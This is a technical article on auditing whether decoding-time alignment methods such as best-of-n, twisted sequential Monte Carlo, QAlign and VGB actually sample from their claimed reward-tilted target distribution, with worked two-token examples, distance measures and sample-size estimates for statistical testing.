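# Auditing whether inference-time alignment samples from its claimed target

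## What does a decoding-time alignment method claim, and how could the claim be false?

Inference-time alignment, or decoding-time alignment, steers a language model's outputs while it generates text, without changing its weights. Typically a second model scores responses, and the method uses those scores to favour some continuations over others. This is useful to people who cannot afford to retrain a model or don't have access to its weights. Many papers that propose such methods claim that the outputs improve, and also that they follow, at least approximately, a specific probability distribution called the target. The second claim is factual and can be wrong, but it is hard to check because nobody can compute the target's probabilities for real text, and for many methods nobody can compute the method's own probabilities either.

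### Responses as draws from a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability that the unmodified model, or base model, gives a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the step probabilities of the tokens in y, written p0(y|x). The base model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt, and generating text means drawing one response according to these probabilities.

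Suppose a model has two tokens, A and B, and its responses are always two tokens long, so there are four possible responses. The first token is A or B with probability 0.5 each. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, A and B each have probability 0.5. Suppose also that someone prefers responses ending in B and gives them a weight of 4, and the rest a weight of 1.

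| Response | Base probability | Weight | Base × weight | Target | Token-by-token reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.237 | 0.346 |
| AB | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.154 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| BB | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.526 | 0.400 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.90 | 1 | 1 |

The target column comes from dividing each product by their sum, 1.90. In general form this is the reward-tilted target:

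target(y|x) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, or score, of response y, and beta controls the reward's influence, which dominates when beta is small and almost disappears when beta is large, leaving the base model nearly unchanged. The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) over all possible responses, and equals 1.90 in the two-token example. Setting beta to 1, with a reward of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) for responses that end in B and zero for the rest, reproduces the example's weights.

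### Why this target and not another

There are many ways to mix a model with a reward. This one has a justification, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out for language models, although the same form appears in information theory from the 1960s and 1970s, as Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, point out. It starts from the objective that developers commonly use when they train a model on human preferences. For a sampler whose outputs have distribution q, the objective is

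J(q) = (average reward under q) − beta × KL(q || p0)

The second term contains the KL divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over draws from q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Without this penalty, as Korbak and colleagues note, the best q puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response.

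Taking logarithms of the target formula and rearranging gives r = beta × (log target − log p0 + log Z). Put that in place of the reward in J(q). The log p0 terms cancel against those in the penalty, and what remains is

J(q) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(q || target)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when q equals the target, so the target is the unique optimum. The most important consequence for an audit, which Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) draw in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, is that a sampler's shortfall in the objective equals beta times its KL divergence to the target. Sampling accurately is therefore equivalent to doing well on the penalised objective.

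A method can get a high reward and still score poorly on the penalised objective. In the two-token example, the target scores log 1.90, or 0.642, on that objective, and the base model scores 0.416. A program that always prints BB gets the maximum reward of 1.386, but its penalty is also 1.386, so it scores zero, below the base model. An auditor who looked only at average reward would rank this program first.

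### The sum that nobody can do

With four responses, Z can be computed by hand in a few seconds. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has 10^500 terms, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that every prompt has its own Z. Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, so anyone with the base probabilities and the reward can work out that BB should appear 1.00/0.45, or about 2.2, times as often as AA. They cannot work out how often either should appear without Z.

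The same sum also makes the text hard to generate. To draw from the target one token at a time, a sampler needs the average weight of each partial response's completions under the base model. Zhao and colleagues call a function that estimates this average a twist function, and Rohatgi and colleagues call it a value function. After A the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, and after B it is 2.5. Multiplying by the base probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.65 and 1.25, which again add up to 1.90, so under the target the first token is A with probability 0.65/1.90, or 0.342.

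Suppose a method skips this look-ahead. It leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged, since an unfinished response has no reward yet, and applies the weights at the second token. The last column of the table shows the result. The second token's probabilities are exactly right given the first token. After A, for example, both the target and this method choose B with probability 0.308. The error is entirely in the first token, which is A half the time instead of about a third of the time.

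Some papers do not claim to avoid this error. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a common token-level rule, which adds a multiple of the partial response's reward to each candidate token's log-probability and renormalises. The paper says that the rule induces a tilted distribution over the next token. This claim is narrower than one about whole responses, and an auditor should not hold it to the wider standard. The result also depends on how the rule scores partial responses. If a lone B counted as "ending in B", the first token in the example would be A with probability 0.2, an error in the opposite direction.

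Some methods use no reward model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed sampling from the power distribution, which is p0(y|x) raised to a power alpha greater than 1 and then renormalised, so that likely responses become more likely. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) recovers this distribution as a special case of the tilted target by setting the reward to beta × (alpha − 1) × log p0(y|x). Wang and colleagues combine a power and a separate reward in one formula.

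Karan and Du also proved that low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power alpha and renormalises at every step, does not sample from the power distribution. In the two-token example with alpha equal to 2, the squared response probabilities are 0.2025, 0.0025, 0.0625 and 0.0625. The power distribution therefore starts with A 62% of the time, because squaring favours the one very likely response, AA. Low-temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5, renormalises, and starts with A 50% of the time. As before, only the first token's distribution is wrong, since the second token has the correct distribution given the first.

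### How far off is a sampler?

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum, over all responses, of the absolute differences in probability. The distance between token-by-token reweighting and the target is 0.158, and the probability that the first token is A differs by this amount. The difference is smaller for the share of responses ending in B, which is 0.632 under the target and 0.554 under the method, a gap of 0.078. With a distance of 0.158, someone who sees one output and must guess which of the two equally likely sources produced it can be right at most 57.9% of the time.

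KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is taken, so an auditor who reads that a sampler is "close in KL" needs to know which direction was measured. For token-by-token reweighting, the divergence is nearly the same both ways, at 0.053 nats from the method to the target and 0.051 from the target to the method. For the program that always prints BB, the divergence from program to target is 0.642 nats, which looks moderate, but the divergence from target to program is infinite because the target gives probability to three responses that the program never produces. Zhao and colleagues measure both directions to catch methods that drop part of the target.

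### Who says what

The published claims vary in strength. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, say that their method, QAlign, converges to sampling from the "optimal aligned distribution", meaning the reward-tilted target, as it spends more computation on a prompt. Wang and colleagues claim that the KL divergence from the target to their sampler, which picks among n candidate responses, shrinks in proportion to 1/n or faster. Rohatgi and colleagues design a random walk over partial responses whose long-run distribution, among complete responses, is exactly the target. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) states that each restart of its chain preserves the power distribution.

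"Preserves" means only that a chain which already has the target distribution will still have it after the next step. It does not limit how long a chain that starts somewhere else takes to get there. Claims about convergence have a similar gap, since no set of outputs from a finite run can contradict a statement about the limit. Talwar and colleagues found that this gap has practical consequences for power samplers under realistic budgets. To be testable, a claim has to specify the settings, the number of steps, and the maximum distance between the outputs and the target.

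All of these claims come from research papers, some with code, and none from a company's description of a service it sells. A provider that states no target has made no such claim, so an auditor would first have to obtain one.

### Two links

Suppose that a provider does adopt a published method and advertises its target. The advertisement then depends on two separate facts:

- Link (a): the stated procedure, run as written, approximates the target.
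- Link (b): the deployed service runs the stated procedure.

Anyone who can run their own copy of the procedure (a reference implementation) can investigate link (a) without contacting the provider. Link (b) concerns what happens on the provider's machines.

Evidence that a provider runs its stated method is not evidence that the method samples from the claimed target, or vice versa. For example, a provider may sincerely believe that token-by-token reweighting samples from the target, and run it. An auditor who compares the service with a reference implementation on a million outputs would correctly find no difference between them, even though the outputs are still 0.158 away from the target.

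A provider could also state an exact procedure but not follow it. For example, the stated procedure might be to draw a response from the base model, keep it if it ends in B, otherwise keep it with probability 1/4, and draw again after each rejection. The auditor runs a reference implementation and confirms that it reproduces the target, but the service returns the first draw every time. Because the stated procedure needs about 2.1 draws per output, this shortcut cuts the provider's computing bill roughly in half. It also leaves the outputs 0.332 away from the target. The auditor could not detect this by testing the reference implementation alone.

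The auditor could instead test the service's outputs directly against the target, where that is possible. A pass supports the advertised result whatever the service is running. A failure does not show whether the provider made a mathematical mistake or ran something other than the stated procedure. The total variation distance from service to target is at most the distance from service to procedure plus the distance from procedure to target, so an auditor can bound the total by bounding both distances, but not by bounding only one.

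Neither link concerns whether the target is a good one. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a distribution that describes the desired behaviour from sampling from it, and either step can fail while the other succeeds. A perfect sampler would therefore pass every test of sampling even if the reward were badly chosen.

### What a test can and cannot conclude

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default statement that the data may contradict. The null hypothesis for link (a) is that the procedure's outputs follow the target. For link (b), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) frames the problem as testing equality between a service and a reference model to which the auditor has full access. A departure from equality may come from compressed weights, further training, a hidden prompt or a different model, so rejecting the null hypothesis does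 not prove bad faith. *CertClaim* (2026) identifies this problem in existing equality tests, which compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider who changes the deployment looks like one who has swapped the model.

Test power is the chance that a test detects a departure of a given size. Suppose an auditor of the two-token sampler collects ten outputs and rejects the claim if seven or more begin with A. If the outputs follow the target, the test wrongly rejects the claim 2.3% of the time. If they come from token-by-token reweighting, it correctly rejects the claim only 17% of the time. A pass on ten outputs is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, and readers can learn almost nothing from a reported pass unless the audit also reports the test's power. Collecting more outputs would increase the power of this test, but not of one that checks only how the second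 token depends on the first, because that dependence is the same under token-by-token reweighting as under the target.

### What the auditor has to work with

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as source code and logs, and notes that third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. These categories serve audits of what a model can do, but a slightly different list of access types is more useful for auditing a claim about sampling.

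An auditor who has only the service's outputs can compare them with those of a reference implementation, which bears on link (b). Testing them against the target also requires the base model's probabilities and, unless the target is a power distribution, the reward model. Together these give the target probability of any response up to the unknown Z. If the base model's weights are public, the auditor can compute its probabilities without the provider's cooperation, but otherwise they may be unavailable. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though one user there still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Faria and Smith's method needs only samples and rewards, so someone could apply it to a closed model and make a claim about a target whose base probabilities no outsider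 can see.

A provider may even fix the sampling settings. According to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many providers' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error when a request sets a non-default temperature. For Claude 5 Sonnet, OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that such settings "will be ignored". Ignoring the setting is worse for an auditor than returning an error, because the auditor could set a temperature, get no error, and draw conclusions about a distribution that the service never used.

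An auditor who knows the target up to Z must still work out q, the sampler's own distribution. For a token-by-token method, q(y) is a product of step probabilities and is easy to compute with access to each step. For a method that grows many candidates and returns one, q(y) is the total probability of every route by which the method could have arrived at y, and that sum is as intractable as Z. Internal traces record the discarded candidates, their weights, and which proposed changes the sampler accepted, so they allow checks on link (a) that finished outputs alone do not.

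An auditor with the code and the recorded random seed can replay a run and check whether it produces the same tokens. This tests link (b) almost directly but gives no new evidence about link (a). The auditor also has to know that the provider did not invent the record afterwards. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which the server publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. With each response, the server sends a second fingerprint that covers the random string it used and the raw scores behind every token. When an auditor later asks, the server must produce a mathematical proof that is consistent with both fingerprints.

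Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries. Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how unequally a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The second task is closer to link (b), although the experiments used small classifiers and did not involve sampling text. The limit of extra queries is clearer for link (a), because further outputs from a service improve the estimate of q but add nothing to what the auditor knows about the reward or the base model.

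## How do the main decoding methods miss their target?

Some decoding methods miss their target however much computation they use, because their rule defines a different distribution. Others would reach the target with unlimited candidates or steps, and miss it only because they use a finite number. An auditor who can increase the computation can tell the two errors apart, because only the second shrinks.

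### Keeping the best of several responses

Best-of-n draws n complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest scorer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact output distribution for the case where no two responses share a reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The method returns y when all n draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself, so

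q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

The two-token example has ties, but the same reasoning applies to groups of responses if the sampler breaks ties at random. A base-model draw ends in A with probability 0.7, so best-of-3 returns a response ending in A only when all three draws do, which has probability 0.343. The share ending in B is then 0.657, against 0.632 under the target. The proportions within each group match the target, so the total variation distance is 0.025.

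Best-of-3 comes much closer to the target than token-by-token reweighting (0.158), but only because n = 3 happens to suit this beta. The distance is 0.122 for best-of-2, 0.128 for best-of-4 and 0.365 for best-of-16. The selection rule does not use beta, only the order of the rewards. As Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, multiplying the reward by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the output distribution of best-of-n, though it does change the tilted target. If responses ending in B had a weight of 40 instead of 4, the target would put 0.945 of its probability on them, but best-of-3 would still put 0.657 there.

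At best, then, best-of-n approximates a different tilted distribution for each n. Faria and Smith derive the beta that fits best-of-n under strong assumptions, including that rewards follow a mixture of Gaussians. If the rewards follow a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ, their formula gives an effective beta of about 0.62σ for 16 candidates and 0.37σ for 256. Wang and colleagues add that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution asymptotically under simplifying assumptions, but may not be close to it for finite n.

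Papers often use the formula log n − (n−1)/n to report the KL divergence from the best-of-n sampler to the base model. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. With only two, equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For best-of-3 in the two-token example, the formula gives 0.432 nats and the true value is 0.270. The formula overstates the divergence when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the overstatement is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a long answer whose most likely wording has probability one in a million, this is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The overstatement can be much larger for a prompt with one short, near-certain answer.

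Even where the formula is accurate, it measures the sampler's distance from the base model, not its distance to the target. A sampler can be exactly as far from the base model as the target is and still draw from a different distribution.

### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses from the base model, but returns candidate i with probability exp(r_i/beta) divided by the sum of that quantity over all n candidates. Here beta does enter, and the distribution converges to the tilted target as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that

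KL(target || q) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weight exp(r/beta) under the base model, divided by its mean. In the two-token example CV² is 0.524. With ten candidates the bound is 0.051 nats and the true divergence is 0.003, so the bound is safe but loose. The total variation distance is 0.143 with three candidates, 0.040 with ten and 0.004 with a hundred. With three candidates the soft rule is actually further from the target than plain best-of-3, which happens to be well tuned, but only the soft rule keeps improving.

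The number of candidates it needs depends heavily on beta. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same source gives a bound of sinh²(1/(2 beta))/n, whatever the reward distribution. Bringing this bound below 0.01 nats takes 28 candidates at beta = 1 and about 550,000 at beta = 0.1.

An auditor should also expect a method that picks among n base-model draws to produce outputs that resemble the base model's too closely. Such a method cannot return any response more than n times as often as the base model does. If the target raises a response's probability by a larger factor, the method returns that response too rarely and returns responses with below-average weights too often.

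A published guarantee for a method of this type may not cover everything the code does. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) draw candidates for each reasoning step from a small model, adjust the rewards for the difference between its probabilities and a larger model's, and apply the soft rule. Their KL theorem covers one such step. The full algorithm also discards the chosen candidate and redraws from the larger model when the adjusted reward falls below a threshold, so testing the full algorithm does not test the theorem. They say that the guarantee does not need the threshold and that the threshold improves performance in experiments.

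In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) still return the highest-reward candidate but randomise the number of candidates. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. If the rewards of base-model draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward x of the returned response has density (μx + 1) exp(μ(x − 1)), which is close to the exponential curve of a tilted target. For each μ, they compared the sampler with the tilted target that has the same average reward, and found numerically that the sampler's KL divergence from the base model exceeds the target's by at most 0.007 nats. When the average rewards match, this excess equals the KL divergence from the sampler to the target, so the total variation distance between them is at most about 0.06.

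This result assumes that rewards are evenly spread. A developer can make them even by converting raw scores to ranks, but the target is then tilted by rank rather than score. Without that assumption, choosing μ for an advertised beta requires the target's average reward, which nobody can get without solving the original problem. In the two-token example, μ = 2.14 reproduces the target exactly, but finding that value requires already knowing that 0.632 of the target's responses end in B.

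### Coverage, and a method with another target

Best-of-n can miss its target and still produce good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how close a method can get to a high true reward when the reward model only estimates that reward. Its results depend on coverage, which measures how well the base model represents some better comparison distribution π*. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/p0(y) over draws from π*. If π* is the tilted target, C equals 1 + CV², so the soft best-of-n bound above also depends on coverage. In the two-token example, C is 1.52.

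Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model responses. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method falls short of π* in true reward by at least (√C × ε)/4. Their upper bound on the shortfall of best-of-n has two terms. One shrinks roughly as C/n, because more draws make it more likely that a good response is among them. The other grows as √n × ε, because more draws make it more likely that the selected response is a poor one with a mistakenly high score. At the best n, this bound scales as ε^(2/3). For an error of 0.01, that is 0.046 before constants, compared with 0.01 under the ideal linear scaling. They also construct cases in which best-of-n does no better than the ε^(2/3) scaling. Best-of-n reaches the ideal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when π*(y)/p0(y) has a modest maximum over all responses and n is slightly larger than that maximum.

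Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which charges more for responses that the base model rarely produces. Its target is

p0(y|x) × max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/beta)

where λ makes the probabilities add to one. The algorithm estimates λ from n draws and then uses rejection sampling: it accepts each new draw with a probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable beta it matches the lower bound up to a constant, and raising n does not push it below its guarantee.

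This distribution differs from the reward-tilted target because the weight rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and a response scoring below λ gets no probability. In the two-token example with beta = 1, responses ending in B get 59.1% of the probability, compared with 63.2% under the exponential tilt. With beta = 0.25, responses ending in A get none, while the exponential tilt would still give them 0.9%. An auditor who tested this method against the exponential tilt would therefore reject a sampler that matched its claimed target.

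Sriraman and Block dispute how much the case against best-of-n matters. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the output to a reference response, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs. By these measures, tuned best-of-n is optimal and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a variant they propose. Both sides agree that too large an n leads best-of-n to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They disagree about answer quality, and neither side's guarantee shows that best-of-n samples from a tilted target.

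### Guiding one token at a time

Token-level methods give every partial response a guide score g. At each step, they multiply each candidate token's base probability by the g of the partial response it would produce, then divide by N, the sum of these products over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is therefore its base probability times the product of g/N over all steps.

This equals the target if g is the true average weight of a partial response's completions and, at the last token, the weight itself. Averaging g over the next token then gives the g of the prefix, so N after any prefix equals that prefix's g. Each N after the first cancels the g from the step before, leaving p0(y|x) times the final weight, divided by Z. With any other guide, the Ns generally do not cancel.

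In the two-token example, token-by-token reweighting has an N of 1.3 after A and 2.5 after B. The method divides AA's product of 0.45 by 1.3 and BB's product of 1.00 by 2.5, whereas the target divides both by 1.90. B, the prefix with better prospects, gets the larger divisor, which cancels its advantage. In longer text, an auditor should look for openings that appear at their base-model rates even though they rarely lead to good completions.

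*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* acknowledges that the whole family has this mismatch, and calls its own calibrated version a heuristic when a token-level decoder uses it.

Other methods train a model to estimate the missing average, but small errors in the estimate accumulate over a response. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which the base model picks each of three tokens, a, b and c, with equal probability, and the target forbids c. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest token is a, and is otherwise correct. With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, a small error for a single token. Over whole responses, however, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19 at 100 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000.

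In another example, the estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it arrives one token late, so it gives every candidate for the next token the same score and the sampler returns the base model's distribution unchanged. An auditor who checked only the size of the estimation error would miss this failure.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound with a similar dependence on length. The bound is e^(2B)/2 times the square root of the summed squared errors in the log estimates, where B is the largest possible magnitude of reward divided by beta. If the errors are equal at every step, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. At B = 5 the multiplier is about 11,000, so the bound is informative only when the estimates are extremely accurate.

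Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors do not accumulate if the estimate is exactly right for some other set of final weights. The sampler then draws exactly from the tilted distribution that those weights define, and the only error is the difference between the two sets of weights.

### Growing many partial responses

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also uses estimates of future weight, but it adds a correction. Zhao and colleagues grow K partial responses, called particles, and repeat three operations at each token:

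1. For each particle, draw the next token from a proposal distribution, which can be the base model.
2. Give the particle an incremental weight: the token's base probability divided by its proposal probability, times the twist function's value for the new partial response divided by its value for the old one. At the last token, the true weight exp(r/beta) replaces the new twist value.
3. Resample: draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so that promising particles multiply and weak ones disappear.

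After the last token, the sampler picks one particle with probability proportional to its final weight. If the sampler never resamples and uses the base model as the proposal, the procedure is soft best-of-n.

The method is not exact even with optimal twists, which in the two-token example equal the true averages of 1.3 after A and 2.5 after B. With base-model proposals and two particles, the outputs are 0.191 away from the target, only slightly closer than soft best-of-2, at 0.206. With one particle, they follow the base model because there is nothing to choose between. Zhao and colleagues also describe a better proposal, which multiplies each token's base probability by the twist. In the example, perfect twists in that proposal make all the weights equal, so a single particle is enough, but in real use the twists are learned.

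The remaining bias comes from how the sampler turns particles into an output. Multiplying together the average weights from all the steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of particles. But each run returns one response, which counts equally whether the run's estimate of Z was high or low. Even a run whose particles are all poor returns one of them. Outputs are therefore biased towards whatever the proposal favours, though this bias shrinks as K grows. Madhow and colleagues note that existing theory for this family and for best-of-n requires the number of particles or candidates to become large, so it guarantees little for a run with eight particles. Zhao and colleagues do offer bounds for measuring the error of a particular sampler.

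Poor twists can also favour the wrong openings. Resampling then eliminates the right ones early, and the exact weight at the last token cannot bring them back. The surviving particles may all descend from one opening, which an auditor can see in the internal trace but not in a single output.

### Revising a finished response

Faria and Smith's QAlign starts from one complete base-model response and revises it repeatedly. At each step it picks a position uniformly at random, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new response y′ in place of the current y with probability

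min(1, exp((r(x,y′) − r(x,y))/beta) × |y|/|y′|)

where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If it rejects y′, it keeps y for another step. This is a Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard way to make a Markov chain settle on a chosen distribution. Z cancels, and so do the base probabilities, because the base model itself wrote the new ending. This is why the method needs no log-probabilities.

The length ratio, which is easy to overlook, corrects for a given position being less likely to be chosen in a longer response. Without it, the chain would converge to the target multiplied by length, and running more steps would not fix the error. A 200-token response would appear twice as often as it should relative to a 100-token response.

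With the correct rule, the chain converges to the target from any start, but only in the limit of infinitely many steps. In the two-token example, its distance from the target falls from 0.332 at the start to 0.189 after one step, 0.031 after five and 0.005 after ten. Convergence is fast here because half of the proposals rewrite the whole response, but in a response of 1,000 tokens only one proposal in a thousand does. After 128 steps, about 88% of chains would never have tried another first token, so their opening words would come directly from the base model. Faria and Smith acknowledge that the shared prefix limits how fast the chain explores. A sign of this problem is a response whose ending reflects the reward but whose opening does not.

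QAlign collects the chain's responses and returns the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar on average to the others. The final answer is therefore not a draw from the target, even if the chain samples the target perfectly. With perfect sampling of the two-token target, a vote over many responses would return BB almost every time, and the distribution of final answers would be 0.474 away from the target. Testing the convergence claim requires the chain's individual states, and so access to the internal trace.

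### Stepping back when the estimate is wrong

Rohatgi and colleagues' own method, VGB, treats generation as a walk on a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and the leaves are complete responses. At each step the walk stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either adds a token, with probability proportional to the token's base probability times the estimated value of the resulting response, or deletes the last token, with probability proportional to the estimated value of the current partial response.

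These rules give each branch a fixed weight, equal to the base probability of the longer response it connects times that response's estimated value. In the long run, the walk crosses each branch equally often in both directions. A complete response has only one branch. If the final values are the true weights, that branch has weight p0(y|x) exp(r/beta), which is the target up to the normalizing constant Z. Errors in the estimated values of partial responses change how much time the walk spends inside the tree, but not the long-run proportions among complete responses.

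For a response of length H, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that roughly H² (1 + ε)⁴ steps bring the distribution of complete responses close to the target in total variation distance, provided every value estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth and the final weights are exact. They also prove that, because the walk may end on a partial response, it needs up to about H restarts, which brings the total to order H³. For a 1,000-token response, that is a billion steps, ignoring constant factors.

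The other result needs the estimates to be accurate only on average and does not need exact final weights, but its guarantee is weaker. VGB produces each response with at least the target's probability divided by 48H(1 + ε)²/δ, except for responses that together hold a fraction δ of the target's probability. With H = 1,000 tokens, δ = 0.1 and no error (ε = 0), the divisor is 480,000. The guarantee keeps typical target responses possible, which is useful for a later best-of-n step, but does not ensure that the outputs resemble the target.

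In the experiments, the walk was stopped at the first complete response to save time, which the paper acknowledges can bias the outputs. In the two-token example, suppose the value estimate is 1 for both A and B. The full walk still has the right long-run proportions, but stopping at the first complete response gives one that starts with A 44% of the time instead of 34%. The stopped walk is 0.100 from the target, closer than token-by-token reweighting at 0.158, but it is not the sampler in the theorem.

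In practice, the shortened walk had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-level guidance on the three-token task with trained value estimates, and its advantage grew with length. When writing test cases for Python functions, it matched the expected distribution of lengths better but did no better on the distribution of data types.

### What to look for in each method

| Method | Stated target | Kind of guarantee | Expected signature of failure |
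|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None fixed; high reward | Exact output formula; bounds on true reward that depend on coverage | Rescaling the reward changes nothing; outputs move past the tilted target as n grows |
| Soft best-of-n | Reward-tilted | KL bound that shrinks as 1/n | Too many low-weight responses, especially at small beta |
| Best-of-Poisson | Reward-tilted | KL of at most 0.007 nats if rewards are evenly spread | Tilt follows the rank of the reward instead of its size |
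| InferenceTimePessimism | Chi-squared target | Near-optimal true reward for a suitable beta | Fails a test against the exponential tilt even when it works |
| Token-level guidance | Often only a next-token tilt | None for whole responses unless the guide is the true average weight | Wrong mix of openings, with plausible later tokens; error grows with length |
| Twisted SMC | Reward-tilted | Unbiased estimate of Z; exact sampling only as K grows | Outputs lean towards the proposal; particles share one opening |
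| QAlign | Reward-tilted, for the chain's states | Convergence in the limit | Openings stay close to the base model's; voted answers vary too little |
| VGB | Reward-tilted | Closeness after about H³ steps if value errors are bounded and final weights exact | Stopping at the first complete response distorts the mix of openings |

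## How many outputs would an auditor need?

An auditor who can compute the target exactly, including Z, still has to test whether the sampler's outputs come from it. This problem is called identity testing, and theorists have worked out how many outputs it requires, up to constant factors. The number is manageable for short or predictable responses but impractically large for ordinary text, unless the auditor can ask the sampler for something other than whole responses.

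### Counting repeats

*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of identity testing. The auditor has a full description of one distribution over N outcomes and can draw samples from another, unknown one. With probability at least 2/3, the auditor must accept if the two are identical and reject if they are at least ε apart in total variation distance. If the distance is between zero and ε, either answer is acceptable. About √N/ε² samples are enough for any known distribution, and no method can test against the uniform distribution with substantially fewer.

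The number of outputs needed can grow with the square root of N, the number of possible responses, because the auditor may have to rely on repeats. Suppose the target is uniform over a million responses, but the sampler draws uniformly from only a random half of them. No single output can reveal the fault, because the auditor does not know which half is missing. The auditor can only look at how often the same response appears twice. Any two outputs match with probability one in 1,000,000 under the target and one in 500,000 under the sampler. A hundred outputs contain 4,950 pairs, so the auditor would almost certainly see no match in either case. With 5,000 outputs, the expected number of matching pairs is 12.5 under the target and 25 under the sampler, which is enough to tell them apart. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) gives this pair of distributions as the well-known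 case that requires order √N samples.

The ε² comes from faults that change each response's probability only slightly. If the sampler makes half the responses slightly too likely and the other half slightly too unlikely, putting it at a total distance of ε from the target, the chance that two outputs match rises only by a factor of 1 + 4ε². The auditor needs on the order of √N/ε² outputs to distinguish that rise from chance variation in the number of matches.

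In the two-token example, N is 4 and token-by-token reweighting is 0.158 from the target, so the formula gives 80 outputs. That is about right, because an ordinary chi-squared test on 80 outputs, set to reject a correct sampler 5% of the time, would reject token-by-token reweighting about 70% of the time.

Greater confidence requires comparatively few extra samples. According to *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), the number of samples grows as (√(N log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε², where δ is the chance of a wrong answer. When N is large, cutting that chance from one in three to one in a million multiplies the number of samples by only about 3.5.

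### The numbers for text

For text, the N that matters is much smaller than the number of possible strings and depends on the distribution's entropy, the average of −log probability. A token with 1 nat of entropy is about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.7 tokens. A 100-token response at that rate has 100 nats of entropy, so nearly all the probability falls on about e^100, or 3 × 10^43, typical responses. An auditor would need about the square root of that number, e^50 or 5 × 10^21 outputs, before dividing by ε². Collecting them at a million responses per second would take about 160 million years.

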